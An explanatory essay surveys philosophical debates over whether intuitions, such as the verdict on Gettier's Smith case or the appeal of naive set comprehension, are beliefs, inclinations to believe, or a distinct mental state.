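# Are intuitions a distinct kind of mental state, or only ordinary judgments, beliefs and hunches?

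## What do philosophers call an intuition, and what would make it a distinct kind?

In philosophy, an intuition is a mental state in which a claim strikes a person as true without their having consciously inferred it. The examples in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intuition* (2012) include the claims that torturing a sentient being for fun is wrong and that a square cannot have five sides. Philosophers rely on intuitions when they argue about knowledge, morality or the mind, but they disagree about what intuitions are. Some think an intuition is simply a belief, or a leaning towards one. Others think it is a conscious state of its own kind, as different from believing as seeing is. The question matters most to those who think people can know some things without evidence from the senses, since they often say people know these things by intuition.

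The most discussed intuition in the theory of knowledge concerns a man called Smith, who has applied for the same job as Jones. The president of the company has assured Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. So Smith has strong evidence that Jones will get the job and has ten coins in his pocket, and he deduces that the successful candidate has ten coins in his pocket. But the president was wrong. Smith will get the job, and he also has ten coins in his own pocket, though he doesn't know it. His conclusion is therefore true, and he believes it with good reason, but does he know it?

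Gettier (1963), in *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?*, thought it clear that Smith does not know his conclusion to be true, and most philosophers have agreed. Gettier's reason was that the claim is true because of the coins in Smith's own pocket, which Smith knows nothing about, while Smith bases his belief on the coins of a man he wrongly expects to get the job. Few readers seem to need this reason before they reach the verdict. Nagel (2007), in *Epistemic Intuitions*, says that following such a story may take effort, but the verdict does not feel like the result of guessing or calculating. Gettier's paper never uses the word "intuition", which later philosophers applied to the verdict.

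### How a verdict counts against a theory

The verdict challenged a familiar definition of knowledge, on which a person knows a claim if and only if it is true, the person believes it, and the person is justified in believing it. Gettier found versions of this definition in the work of Roderick Chisholm and A. J. Ayer, two leading philosophers of the 1950s. His argument assumes that people can be justified in believing something false, as Smith is about Jones. It also assumes that someone who is justified in believing one claim, and who deduces another from it, is justified in believing the second claim too. On these assumptions, Smith meets every condition in the definition, so if he still lacks knowledge, the conditions are not sufficient. According to Nagel, dozens of attempts to repair the definition followed over the next two decades, and philosophers rebutted a series of them with increasingly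 strange stories.

Plato had already argued in this way. In his *Theaetetus*, Theaetetus proposes that knowledge is true belief. Socrates responds by describing a lawyer who charms a jury into believing, correctly, that his client is innocent. Theaetetus grants at once that the jury does not know he is innocent, and both men take the story to refute the proposal.

Philosophers now call this the method of cases. Edouard Machery, one of its critics, explains in The Brains Blog's *Philosophy Within Its Proper Bounds* that a case is just a description of an actual or possible situation, which philosophers use to test a claim about how things must be. A definition of knowledge is such a claim, so a merely possible exception will sink it, and nobody has to find a real Smith. Spelled out, the argument runs:

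1. Someone could be in Smith's position.
2. Necessarily, anyone in Smith's position has a justified true belief and lacks knowledge.
3. So there could be justified true belief without knowledge.

In symbols, the definition is □∀x∀p(JTB(x,p) ↔ K(x,p)), which means that, necessarily, a person knows a proposition exactly when they have a justified true belief in it. The conclusion, ◇∃x∃p(JTB(x,p) ∧ ¬K(x,p)), contradicts this because it means that someone could have a justified true belief in a proposition without knowing it.

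The intuition apparently supplies step 2, but step 2 as it stands is false. The philosopher Timothy Williamson pointed out that Gettier's text leaves a good deal open, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Logical Structure of the Method of Cases* reconstructs his argument. Suppose a reliable friend in the personnel office had also told Smith, without naming anyone, that the successful candidate has ten coins in his pocket. Nothing in the text strictly rules this out, and Smith would then know after all. Williamson therefore weakened step 2 to a claim about what would be so if someone were in Smith's position. Critics object that such a claim depends on what the actual world is like, so a person would need ordinary evidence for it. Anna-Sara Malmgren proposed a weaker claim, that it is possible to be in Smith's position and have a justified true belief without knowledge. This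 is enough by itself to refute the definition. It also fits better with the thought that one can reach the verdict from an armchair, although there are objections to it too.

Philosophers use the same method throughout the field. Suppose a transplant surgeon could save five dying patients by secretly killing one healthy visitor for her organs. Most people who hear the story find it wrong for the surgeon to do this. Their verdict counts as only prima facie evidence against the theory that the right act is always the one that produces the most well-being. Prima facie evidence stands unless something defeats it, so a defender of the theory can still argue that the verdict is a mistake.

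Gettier's argument refers to Smith's beliefs, but not to the state of mind of the philosopher who gives it or of any reader. But if someone asks what entitles a philosopher to the premise about Smith, a natural reply is that it seems true on reflection, and that reply is about the philosopher's own state of mind. Some philosophers reject this reply, saying that justification comes from arguments and that intuitions hardly figure in philosophical practice at all. Those who accept it need to explain what the state is and why anyone should trust it.

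### Belief, judgment and the a priori

Pust (2017) reports in *Intuitions, philosophical appeals to* that almost everyone agrees intuitions are mental states with propositions as their content. A proposition is what a sentence expresses. For example, "snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiss" express the same proposition. A propositional attitude is a mental state directed at a proposition. Smith believes the proposition that Jones will get the job, Jones presumably hopes it is true, and a colleague who dislikes Jones may dread it.

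Belief is the attitude of taking something to be so. In ordinary English the word can suggest doubt or long reflection, but philosophers use it without either suggestion. The examples in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) include the beliefs that we have heads and that a coffee mug is on the desk. Only a few of a person's beliefs can be at the front of their mind at once, so philosophers distinguish occurrent from dispositional states. An occurrent state is happening now. A dispositional state is a standing readiness, in the way that dry salt is ready to dissolve in water. If Harry thinks plaid ties are hideous, he holds that belief dispositionally while he sleeps and occurrently when the thought comes to him.

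A judgment, in the sense relevant here, is an occurrent state. George Bealer, in his part of Bealer and Strawson's *The Incoherence of Empiricism*, calls judgments a kind of occurrent belief. Others distinguish judgment from belief. Schwitzgebel (2008), in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, argues that when someone sincerely affirms that the races are intellectually equal but keeps acting and reacting as if they were not, their occurrent judgment diverges from their dispositional belief. So "an intuition is a judgment" and "an intuition is a belief" are not quite the same proposal.

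A priori justification does not rest on sense experience, on introspection (awareness of one's own mind) or on memory of either. We can be justified in believing that if Ann is taller than Bob, and Bob is taller than Carl, then Ann is taller than Carl, without measuring anyone. But to be justified in believing that Ann is taller than Bob, we have to look or ask someone who has looked. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Priori Justification and Knowledge*, a priori justification seems to come from reason alone, or from understanding the proposition, and a belief justified this way can be false. For example, one might be justified a priori in believing that every event has a cause, although many physicists think that some subatomic events have none.

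### What "distinct" can mean

People who say that intuitions are, or are not, a distinct category may be talking about quite different things.

Philosophers who speak of intuitions may mean a distinct mental state. Wanting it to rain is a different state from believing that it will, and no set of beliefs about the weather amounts to wanting rain. Philosophers call a state *sui generis* ("of its own kind") when it does not reduce to other familiar states. If intuitions are sui generis, a complete list of someone's beliefs, inclinations, wishes and perceptions would leave out their intuitions.

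They may instead mean a distinct process that produces ordinary mental states. Suppose two pupils believe that 5³ is 125. One has just worked it out, and the other remembers it from last year. The processes differ, but both pupils have an ordinary belief about a number. Intuition could likewise be a special way of arriving at ordinary beliefs. When philosophers speak of a "faculty" of intuition, some may mean only that some process or other produces intuitions.

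Or they may mean a distinct source of justification, which does not require a distinct state. The belief about Ann and Carl may be the same type of belief as the belief that Carl lives in Leeds, yet a person could be justified in holding the first, but not the second, just by understanding it. A distinct state can also fail to provide justification. Déjà vu is a peculiar and recognisable experience, but having it is a poor reason to think one has been in the place before. A distinct process can fail in the same way, as wishful thinking is a special way of forming beliefs but does not justify them.

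Finally, intuitions may have nothing distinctive in common except the word. "Weed" is a useful word, but weeds are grouped together because gardeners do not want them, and they share no structure or ancestry that other plants lack. *Abduction by Philosophers* (Andow 2016) describes a similar use of "intuition" as a vague label for pretheoretic beliefs, the judgments people are disposed to make about cases, and other things. Gold is different, because what a chemist learns from one sample carries over to the rest. Philosophers call categories of this sort natural kinds. A kind can also exist before there is a word for it, so the absence of "intuition" from Gettier's paper does not settle whether Gettier relied on one.

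Running these meanings together causes confusion. Machery sorts theories of what a case elicits into three families. According to the family he calls exceptionalist, the response is either not a judgment or an unusual sort of judgment. This family therefore includes both the view that readers of Gettier's story have a special experience and the view that they make a judgment with a priori justification. Evidence that no special experience exists would refute the first view but would not affect the second.

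### Four test cases

Four examples test any account of what intuitions are. One is the verdict on Smith, the standard example of an intuition, so an account that did not cover it would be about something else. The verdict concerns a single imaginary person, arrives without conscious steps, and can contradict a theory that the reader held until that moment.

The naive comprehension principle about sets is a harder case. A set is a collection that counts as one thing, and the principle is that for any condition you can state, there is a set of exactly the things that meet it. The condition "is a teacup" gives the set of all teacups, and even an impossible condition, such as "is a round square", gives the empty set. Most people who understand the principle find it obvious, but Bertrand Russell discovered in about 1901 that it is false.

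The set of teacups is not a teacup, so it is not a member of itself. The set of all sets, if there is one, is a set, so it would be a member of itself. By the principle, there is a set, R, of exactly the things that are not members of themselves. If R is a member of itself, it fails the condition for being in R, so it is not a member. If R is not a member of itself, it meets the condition, so it is a member. This contradiction is Russell's paradox. Russell wrote to the logician Gottlob Frege about it in June 1902, while the second volume of Frege's main work on the foundations of arithmetic was in press. Frege had to add a hurried appendix, because his system implied the principle.

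A well-known story has the same logical form. A village barber shaves all and only the villagers who do not shave themselves. Does he shave himself? Most people conclude that there is no such barber, since nothing made them think there had to be one. R is different, because the principle made them think it had to exist. The principle is a good test because its appeal can survive the proof against it. Bealer knows the paradox and does not believe the principle, yet he reports in Bealer and Strawson that it still seems true to him. An account of intuition has to describe his condition, and whether someone can have an intuition without the matching belief depends largely on cases like his.

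The other two test cases concern the limits of the category. A mother hears that the police have arrested her son and immediately senses that he is innocent, but cannot say what this sense is based on. In everyday English this is an intuition, as is an archaeologist's feeling about where an ancient site lies. But her claim is about one actual event, and an alibi or a fingerprint could settle it, while evidence of that sort could not settle whether Smith knows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy excludes cases like hers from the kind of intuition that interests philosophers, and calls this a plausible assumption, though some dispute it. An account that includes her case is therefore not wrong for that reason alone, but it has to explain what she shares with Gettier's readers, and an account that excludes it has to explain what she lacks.

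Someone who looks out of a window and sees that it is raining meets the rough definition of an intuition, because the claim that it is raining strikes them as true immediately and without conscious inference. Yet nobody would call this an intuition, and any justification for the claim comes from the senses. The case can be used to test whether an account identifies something particular to intuitions or only describes what it is like for anything to be obvious.

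## Are intuitions simply beliefs?

On the simplest account, Gettier's readers are reporting a belief. David Lewis took this view in 1983, in a remark quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy: "Our 'intuitions' are simply opinions; our philosophical theories are the same." For Lewis, these opinions differ only in how firmly people hold them and how sophisticated they are.

The remark fits Lewis's view of how to do philosophy. According to Nolan's *Lewis's Philosophical Method*, he denied that common sense comes from an infallible faculty of intuition. He thought philosophers should be slow to abandon what they already believe because, with their limited powers, they could not expect to do better by starting afresh. Beebee (2018), in *Philosophical Scepticism and the Aims of Philosophy*, takes from Lewis the idea that philosophers should look for "equilibria", roughly, stable combinations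 of opinions, that can withstand examination. On this view, someone who gives up the definition of knowledge because of the Smith case is giving up one opinion to keep another that they hold more firmly.

Philosophers call an account doxastic, from the Greek *doxa*, "opinion", if it holds that intuitions are beliefs, judgments, or leanings towards belief or judgment. Much of the appeal of such accounts is their simplicity. Philosophers already need beliefs to explain actions such as carrying an umbrella, so if intuitions are beliefs, there is no need to posit a new mental state or a special faculty to produce it. Doxastic accounts also fit the fact that people usually believe what they find intuitive.

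Nimtz (2010), in *Saving the Doxastic Account of Intuitions*, argues that the view that intuitions are beliefs also fits how philosophers use imaginary cases. In Frank Jackson's story, a scientist called Mary learns every physical fact about colour vision while confined to a black-and-white room. Jackson expects readers to judge that she will learn something when she first sees red, and to regard the story as their justification. If someone challenges the judgment, its defenders will repeat the story. It is hard to see what a mental state besides the judgment would add to this.

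Beliefs also last in the way intuitions do. We say that someone has the intuition about Smith even while they are thinking about something else. No particular feeling has to go with a belief, which Nimtz counts as an advantage of the view that intuitions are beliefs. Someone may feel puzzlement and insight on first meeting a Gettier case and something closer to numbness after years of teaching it, but the intuition is the same.

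### Three definitions

Lewis's remark suggests that, for any claim p, a person has the intuition that p if and only if they believe that p. This definition covers the verdict on Smith, but it is far too broad. I may believe that I am hungry, or believe a theorem because a mathematician told me it was proved, without finding either claim intuitive.

If intuitions are simply beliefs, then the belief that it is raining, formed by looking out of the window, is an intuition too. Lewis might have accepted this, since his point was that intuitions have no special standing among our opinions. But anyone who wants to know what sets intuitions apart from other beliefs needs a narrower definition.

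One way to narrow it is to look at how the belief arose. Gopnik and Schwitzgebel (1998), in *Whose Concepts Are They, Anyway?*, count a judgment as an intuition if the person did not reach it by explicit reasoning that they could consciously observe. This excludes a pupil's belief that 5³ is 125 when the pupil has just worked it out, and a reader's belief in a theorem at the end of a long proof. It still includes the verdict on Smith and the mother's sense that her son is innocent.

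Philosophers who think that all knowledge rests on experience tend to like this definition. Hilary Kornblith, one of them, compares the philosopher to a rock collector, according to the Harvard University course handout *A Naturalistic Account of Intuitions* (2007). The collector starts with obvious samples of an interesting stone and looks for the underlying properties they share. As her theory improves, it shapes her judgments about what belongs in the collection, and she may throw out some of the first samples. Kornblith thinks that intuitions about knowledge are like the collector's early judgments. They start the inquiry but carry little weight later unless the theory supports them.

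Devitt (2012), in *Intuitions*, gives the example of a palaeontologist who sees a bit of white stone sticking out of grey rock and thinks "a pig's jawbone". She may be quite sure without being able to explain how she knows. We trust her because she has spent years studying old bones. Devitt thinks that philosophers judge Smith's case in the same way, drawing on a lifetime's experience of telling people who know things from people who don't. On this view, the palaeontologist, the philosopher and the mother all make the same kind of judgment, though the palaeontologist's judgments are probably the most reliable.

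But many beliefs come without conscious reasoning. On this definition, the pupil who remembers from last year that 5³ is 125 has an intuition, and so does the person at the window. Devitt admits that we would not ordinarily call "That grass is brown" an intuition when someone is looking at scorched grass, and suggests that perhaps we save the word for judgments that are not really obvious. That would exclude the belief that it is raining, but it would also exclude the judgment that a square cannot have five sides, which is just as obvious.

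Ludwig (2007), in *The Epistemology of Thought Experiments*, objects that Gopnik and Schwitzgebel's definition also covers judgments about how Bob will probably react to an insult, which philosophers never had in mind. Rowbottom, in *Intuitions in Science*, adopts the definition and applies it to a similar case from physics, Simon Stevin's thought experiment about a loop of chain hanging over a triangular prism. Stevin took it that the chain would stay still. Rowbottom is inclined to think that we expect this because we have seen similar things, such as a coat hanging on a peg. Devitt could accept this judgment as an intuition. So whether the definition is too broad here depends partly on whether the verdict on Smith also comes from experience, and Ludwig thinks it does not.

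Ludwig defines an intuition as an occurrent judgment formed solely on the basis of competence in the concepts involved. Competence here means skill in applying a concept correctly, so someone can say whether Smith knows without being able to define knowledge. The judgment that it is raining no longer counts as an intuition, because understanding what rain is isn't enough to know whether it is raining. The mother's belief no longer counts either, since it depends on what she knows about her son.

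This is a big improvement, but it makes intuitions reliable by definition and means that people can be wrong about whether they are having one. Ludwig accepts both consequences. He uses "intuition" much as we use "remember". A person who sincerely describes a childhood holiday that never took place only seems to remember it. In the same way, a judgment that depends even partly on a misreading of the story, or on a background belief about the world, only seems to be an intuition.

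Before Russell's letter, Frege accepted the false comprehension principle. If competence with the concept of a set cannot by itself lead to a false judgment, his judgment was not an intuition. Ludwig might reply that the word "set", as Frege's contemporaries used it, had contradictory rules and so expressed no concept, which is what he says about some words that generate paradoxes. But without a concept, there is no competence for the judgment to rest on. Either way, Frege's state of mind falls outside the definition, although to him it was presumably just like accepting a true principle. The definition sorts judgments by their source and leaves open what the true and false ones have in common.

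Another difficulty is that Ludwig's definition could count some consciously inferred conclusions as intuitions. He says that the right answer about a case may be far from obvious, and that reaching it may take complex inferences from the principles governing a concept. A conclusion reached this way could then be an intuition, even though it would not have struck the person as true without conscious inference. Ludwig does not insist that intuitions are beliefs, only that they can be, and he says that what matters is how they come about. His definition is therefore compatible with Lewis being wrong about what sort of state they are.

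### Intuition without belief

All three definitions share a weakness that no restriction on the source of the belief can repair. On each of them, a person who lacks the belief lacks the intuition. Bealer's report about the comprehension principle suggests that this is false:

1. Bealer has the intuition that, for any condition, there is a set of exactly the things that meet it.
2. He believes that this principle is false, because he knows Russell's paradox.
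3. If his intuition were a belief, he would believe that the principle is true and also believe that it is false.
4. He does not hold these contradictory beliefs.
5. So his intuition is not a belief.

A defender of Lewis might reject step 4, since people do hold contradictory beliefs. But they usually do so because they have never compared them, and Bealer has compared these two and chosen between them. Nimtz grants the step even though he defends a doxastic account. He thinks that someone who says "I believe it's false, but I still have the intuition that it's true" is sometimes admitting to conflicting beliefs, but can say this about the comprehension principle without admitting to any inconsistency.

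The argument also applies to someone who is undecided. Take three claims: a huge heap of sand in the desert is a dune, removing one grain never turns a dune into something else, and a single grain is not a dune. They cannot all be true, because the first two imply that removing grains one at a time would eventually leave a one-grain dune. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a person faced with a paradox might suspend belief about all the claims while still finding each one intuitive. Such a person has no contradictory beliefs to explain away. A defender of Lewis would have to say that the person still believes all three claims and is wrong to think they have suspended judgment.

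Bealer compares his condition to seeing an optical illusion. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length end in arrowheads, which point outwards on one line and inwards on the other. The line whose arrowheads point inwards looks longer, even to someone who has measured both and doesn't believe they are unequal. Bealer says that how the comprehension principle seems to him is likewise distinct from what he believes about it. The moral philosopher Shelly Kagan has suggested that some moral intuitions may be illusions of this sort, which keep their appeal after we know better. Nagel describes a similar example from Rudolf Carnap, in which a room seems warmer to someone coming in from a snowstorm than to someone coming from a sauna, even if both trust the thermometer.

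Nimtz thinks the comparison is weaker than it looks. The illusion survives whatever we learn, but Russell's proof might well make someone lose the intuition. This does little harm to Bealer, who needs only some people to keep it. Nimtz's other point is better. Seeing the lines is a detailed experience with a character of its own, whereas the thought about sets has no more detail than a belief about them would. When we stop believing the illusion, we know that a visual experience remains, because we had reason to recognise such experiences before anyone drew the lines. What remains when someone stops believing the comprehension principle is still in dispute. The comparison makes it easier to accept that something can seem true to a person who does not believe it, but it gives little reason to think that the seeming is an experience.

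### A belief or an inclination

Nimtz's own explanation of what is left begins with a detective story. Watson believes, on good evidence, that Moriarty murdered McDuff. Holmes then discovers that Moriarty was in London that night, so he cannot be the murderer. Watson now says that Holmes has convinced him, but that it still seems to him that Moriarty is guilty. These statements are consistent, because Watson believes that Moriarty is innocent but is also inclined to believe that he is guilty, in the sense that he would believe it if he went by the original evidence alone.

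The alibi is an overriding defeater, because it outweighs the original evidence without removing its support. If Holmes had instead shown that someone forged the evidence, he would have given Watson an undercutting defeater, which removes the support the evidence seemed to give. According to Nimtz, Russell's paradox, like the alibi, is an overriding defeater for the comprehension principle. Bealer believes the principle is false but is still inclined to believe it, since he would believe it if he set the paradox aside. So step 1 of the argument is true only if "intuition" means an inclination to believe, which is why Nimtz defines an intuition as either a belief or an inclination to believe. Peter van Inwagen had already suggested something similar.

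This explains how Bealer can speak as he does without contradicting himself, but it is less clear that it captures what he is talking about. Suppose Ann hears a forecast of rain in Leeds, and then Carl phones from Leeds to say that it is dry. If Ann went by the forecast alone, she would believe that it was raining there, so she has an inclination in Nimtz's sense. Yet it need not seem true to her that it is raining in Leeds while she is talking to Carl, whereas the comprehension principle does seem true to Bealer while he is thinking about Russell's proof.

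Watson's evidence also differs from Bealer's in that it consists of physical clues, which would be there however things seemed to him. Bealer's evidence, as Nimtz describes such cases, is that the principle is simple and we can find no fault with it. But finding no fault with a principle, once we have set aside the proof against it, may amount to little more than its seeming true. If so, the inclination rests on the seeming it was supposed to replace. Nimtz concedes that his argument does not exclude this possibility. He says that excluding it would require an explanation of how philosophers reach their verdicts that never appeals to seemings, and he does not attempt one.

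Nimtz's definition of intuition contains an "or", but such a definition can still describe a single kind of thing. A sibling is a brother or a sister, and all siblings share a parent with someone. The word "jade", however, covers two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, which look alike but have different chemical compositions. Nimtz seems to treat intuition more like jade, because he says that the word "intuition" is ambiguous. In one sense it refers to the beliefs that philosophers use as evidence, such as the verdict on Smith. In the other it refers to inclinations that people acknowledge but do not trust, such as Bealer's.

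This definition has an odd result. Suppose the comprehension principle went on appealing to Frege after he read Russell's letter, as it does to Bealer. His intuition was a belief before the letter and a mere inclination afterwards, so the word "intuition" came to refer to a different kind of state, although the principle may have appealed to him exactly as before. Nimtz does allow that a person can have the belief and the inclination together. If Frege had both before the letter and only the inclination afterwards, the inclination is a better candidate for the intuition because it lasted. Dropping "a belief or" from the definition would also stop it from counting every belief about the weather as an intuition simply because it is a belief.

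## Are intuitions inclinations or dispositions to believe?

If Frege's intuition could outlast his belief, perhaps it was only an inclination to believe. Peter van Inwagen suggested, in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, that some intuitions are "the tendencies that make certain beliefs attractive to us". Such a tendency moves a person towards accepting a claim, but they may not accept it. Van Inwagen thought that other intuitions were beliefs, but some philosophers think all intuitions are tendencies of this kind.

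On the simplest dispositional account, a person has the intuition that p if and only if they are disposed to believe that p. Like Nimtz's account, this is compatible with Bealer finding the comprehension principle intuitive without believing it.

Defining intuitions as dispositions to believe counts far too many states as intuitions. Someone sitting with their back to the window is disposed to believe that it is raining, since they would believe it if they turned round. A person can also be disposed to believe a complex theorem, because they would believe it if they reasoned correctly, even though it might now seem false to them. A person would come to believe almost any true claim under some conditions, so the definition has to specify which conditions count.

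### Believing on understanding alone

Ernest Sosa, a leading epistemologist, proposed that the relevant condition is merely understanding the claim. Koksvik (2011), in the thesis *Intuition*, explains the definition Sosa gave in 1998, on which a person has the intuition that p at a particular time if and only if:

1. If the person merely understood p well enough at that time, with no relevant perception, introspection or reasoning to go on, they would believe it.
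2. They do understand p at that time.
3. p is abstract, which means roughly that it does not mention particular things.

Like Ludwig's, this definition excludes the belief that it is raining and the mother's belief about her son, since neither comes from understanding alone. It also excludes belief in the theorem, which takes reasoning. On this definition, Bealer does have an intuition, because he would believe the comprehension principle if he understood it and had no proof against it. The verdict on Smith is also an intuition, if we read it as the general claim that anyone in such a position would lack knowledge. Without the second condition, people would have intuitions about countless claims they had never considered.

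Unlike Ludwig's definition, Sosa's allows intuitions to be false, since people can believe something false when they have only their understanding to go on, as Frege did.

### The driver in traffic

Bealer (1998), in *Intuition and the Autonomy of Philosophy*, objects that an intuition cannot be a disposition. While writing, he says, he is inclined to believe countless things about numbers, but he is having no intuitions about them because his mind is occupied. To have one, he would need something to happen in his mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia makes the same point with a woman driving home in heavy traffic. She is disposed to believe the comprehension principle the whole time, but it strikes her as true when someone asks her about it and not while she is busy with the traffic. She can also tell by introspection when she is having an intuition, but it is much harder to tell that way what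 one would believe in other circumstances.

Earlenbaugh and Molyneux (2009), in *If Intuitions Must Be Evidential then Philosophy is in Big Trouble*, argue that intuitions are inclinations to believe, and that a person can have an intuition without it occurring in their mind at the time. They point out that "Gettier has the intuition that p" can be true while Gettier is asleep. We are aware of our intuitions only when they are conscious, but Earlenbaugh and Molyneux think that inferring from this that intuitions are always conscious is like inferring that the refrigerator light is always on because it is on whenever we look.

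But "Ann smokes" can also be true while Ann is asleep, even though smoking happens at particular times. The sentence about Gettier may likewise mean that the claim strikes him as true whenever he considers it. Even if we also use "intuition" for the standing state, when the driver considers the principle, something happens to her that was not happening in traffic, and a purely dispositional account leaves it out.

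Sosa allowed for a fourth condition, that the person is thinking about p at the time. This handles the case of the driver, but the four conditions are still not sufficient for having an intuition. A logician might work on Russell's paradox for so long that the comprehension principle now strikes her as plainly false. She would still believe it if she had only her understanding to go on, and she is thinking about it now, so she meets all four conditions even though she no longer has the intuition.

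Bealer uses a similar case against an earlier proposal of Sosa's that even visual appearances are inclinations to believe. A certain drawing can look like a duck or a rabbit. Suppose a man would see it as a rabbit if left alone, but we tell him to look for a duck and he sees one. He is still disposed to believe, if left alone, that it is a rabbit, but it does not look like a rabbit to him now. Requiring that he be aware of his disposition would not help, because he could be aware of it and still see a duck. Bealer adds that introspective awareness is itself a kind of seeming, so explaining seemings in terms of it would lead to a regress.

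### A felt attraction

A better response to Bealer is that an intuition is an inclination the person feels at the time. According to *A Virtue-Based Account of Intuitions* (2007), a Harvard seminar handout, Sosa later came to think that an intuition is a conscious attraction to assent to a claim, triggered simply by considering it with understanding. Koksvik suspects that this is a version of the earlier account. But if the attraction has to be conscious, the driver does not have an intuition in traffic, and neither does the logician who no longer feels drawn to the principle.

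In *Virtuous intuitions*, Boghossian (2009) gives an example of an attraction that persists against one's better judgment. There are as many even numbers as whole numbers, because each whole number can be paired with its double (1 with 2, 2 with 4, 3 with 6 and so on) without leaving any out. Boghossian knows this and is not disposed to believe that there are more whole numbers, but he still finds the idea tempting.

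Sosa's account is appealing partly because it explains seemings in terms of something familiar. Boghossian (2016), in *Intuitions and the Understanding*, notes that many philosophers say they detect no special intellectual experience when they respond to thought experiments. But everyone knows what it is to assent to something, and being drawn to assent does not sound mysterious.

However, people feel drawn to believe things for many reasons. Someone may be drawn to believe in a pleasant afterlife because the idea is comforting, and the mother may be drawn to believe that her son is innocent because she loves him. Sosa thinks perception involves attraction too. If we join the ends of the two Müller-Lyer lines with parallel lines, we are no longer tempted to think them unequal. Sosa argues that the lines in our visual image have not changed length, so the temptation must have been separate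 from the visual experience. Boghossian doubts this argument because it treats a visual experience as a sort of inner picture containing lines that have lengths. But if Sosa is right, the person at the window is attracted to a claim in the same way as Gettier's readers, and only the source of the attraction differs.

This is why Sosa requires that the attraction come from understanding alone, and one of Bealer's examples shows why the requirement matters. Chemists discovered that gold has atomic number 79 by investigating gold. Suppose a surgeon altered a man's brain so that he felt inclined to believe this whenever he thought about it, though he knew no chemistry. Bealer says the man still could not intuit that gold has atomic number 79, because if he could, it would be a priori. Earlenbaugh and Molyneux reply that they don't count every inclination to believe as an intuition, and the man's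 might be of another kind. Sosa can explain why it is, since the man's attraction comes from the surgery and not from understanding.

But the man might not be able to tell. The handout raises a similar objection about prejudice, which may feel just like intuition to the person who has it. Sosa replies that perception and memory also have misleading counterparts, and that nobody should expect to tell the real thing from the counterpart in every case. That seems right, but it suggests that Sosa has described a state that can have good or bad causes. If so, an intuition differs from a prejudice in its origin, and the two could otherwise be the same kind of state.

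### Do philosophers use intuitions as evidence?

Earlenbaugh and Molyneux (2009), in *Intuitions Are Inclinations to Believe*, argue that philosophers do not treat intuitions as evidence. This is different from saying that intuitions are not evidence. Medieval courts treated many things as evidence of witchcraft that were not, and an experienced police officer's hunch may be good evidence that nobody takes seriously.

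Their argument begins by distinguishing mental states that are belief-entailing from those that are not. A state is belief-entailing if anyone who is in it towards a claim believes the claim. Regret is belief-entailing, because it is contradictory to say "I regret that it is raining, but I don't believe that it is raining". Hope is not, because people can hope that it is raining without believing that it is.

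A state is credence-entailing if being in it towards a claim requires having some credence, or degree of confidence, in that claim. All belief-entailing states are credence-entailing, but suspicion entails credence without entailing belief. I can suspect that it is raining without quite believing it, but not if I have completely ruled it out.

Suppose I believe that if it is raining, I need an umbrella. If I am sad that it is raining, I can sensibly conclude that I need an umbrella, because anyone who is sad that it is raining believes that it is. I can also draw this conclusion if I suspect that it is raining. But I cannot draw it if I merely hope that it is raining, since I may hope for rain while being certain that there is none.

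One exception is "I seem to see that it is raining, so I need an umbrella." This is good reasoning because seeming to see rain is prima facie evidence that it is raining, although a person who knows that they are hallucinating can seem to see rain while giving no credence to the claim that it is raining. A mental state might therefore support a conclusion in two ways. The person might be able to reason from its content, or being in the state might be a sign that the content is true.

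Earlenbaugh and Molyneux think that philosophers do not use intuitions in either way:

1. If philosophers use intuitions as evidence, they either treat having an intuition as a sign that its content is true, or reason from the content just because they find it intuitive.
2. If they treated having an intuition as a sign of truth, they would do so whoever had it.
3. They do not, because they will believe that it is raining if Jones seems to see rain, but they will not adopt a philosophical view because Jones finds it intuitive.
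4. It is bad reasoning to rely on a claim just because one is in a certain state towards it, unless the state is credence-entailing.
5. Intuitions are not credence-entailing, since someone who knows Russell's proof can find the comprehension principle intuitive while giving it no credence.
6. So, if philosophers generally reason well, they do not use intuitions as evidence.

The third step is doubtful. I may ignore Jones's intuition about Smith only because I can consider the case myself, just as I would not ask Jones about the rain if I were standing at the window. If I found that nearly everyone disagreed with my verdict on Smith, I would have a reason to reread the story, which would be odd if I gave other people's intuitions no weight.

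The first step may also overlook states that support a belief without supplying a premise for an inference. Seeing, which is not credence-entailing, is apparently one of them. People who look out of the window and believe that it is raining do not usually reason from the premise that they seem to see rain. Intuitions might support beliefs in the same way. Earlenbaugh and Molyneux treat a move straight from an intuition to a belief as an inference with no other premises, but someone who compares intuition to sight will deny that it is an inference at all.

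### Shared inclinations

If intuitions are not evidence, their role in philosophy needs another explanation. Earlenbaugh and Molyneux imagine a philosopher called Harry who is strongly inclined to believe four claims. Nearly all his colleagues share this inclination, but none of them knows why, and they cannot support the claims with anything more appealing. Harry makes a career of refuting theories that conflict with the four claims. Occasionally a defender of such a theory asks him for an argument, and Harry secretly thinks that these people are lying about what they believe. His community behaves much as philosophers do when they appeal to intuition.

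On this view, an inclination to believe something leads to believing it unless something opposes the inclination, just as an inclination to go to bed leads to going to bed. This is why the intuition that Smith lacks knowledge in Gettier's case produces that belief and not some other. A reader asked why they hold the belief can reply that it is intuitive, much as someone might explain ordering soup by saying they were inclined to have it. Arguments like Gettier's succeed because nearly everyone in the audience shares the inclination.

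Earlenbaugh and Molyneux favour this account partly because nobody has a good explanation of how intuitions could reliably track the things philosophers ask about, such as abstract objects and merely possible situations. The epistemologist Alvin Goldman suggested that philosophers are studying their own concepts, which they might well know about by reflection alone. Earlenbaugh and Molyneux reply that many philosophers want to know what the world is like, and that their intuitions can still persuade other people even without a reliable connection to the facts.

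This may explain why philosophers gave up the old definition of knowledge, but it does not show whether they were right to. Wanting soup is a good reason to order it, but being inclined to believe a claim is not obviously a reason to think it true. Earlenbaugh and Molyneux accept that a persuasive argument may fail to justify its conclusion. They allow that some inclinations to believe may be reliable, perhaps because such inclinations helped our ancestors survive, but suspect that reliability varies greatly by subject.

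They also claim that their view accounts for a distinction that simpler theories miss. John may not find a claim intuitive because he has never considered it, in which case he has no inclination to believe it. He may instead find it unintuitive, which means he is inclined not to believe it, or find its negation intuitive, which means he is inclined to believe the negation. A defender of seemings could say that a claim can seem doubtful as well as true or false, but would then have to explain why finding the same claim both intuitive and unintuitive creates a tension. If these are opposing inclinations, we should expect the tension.

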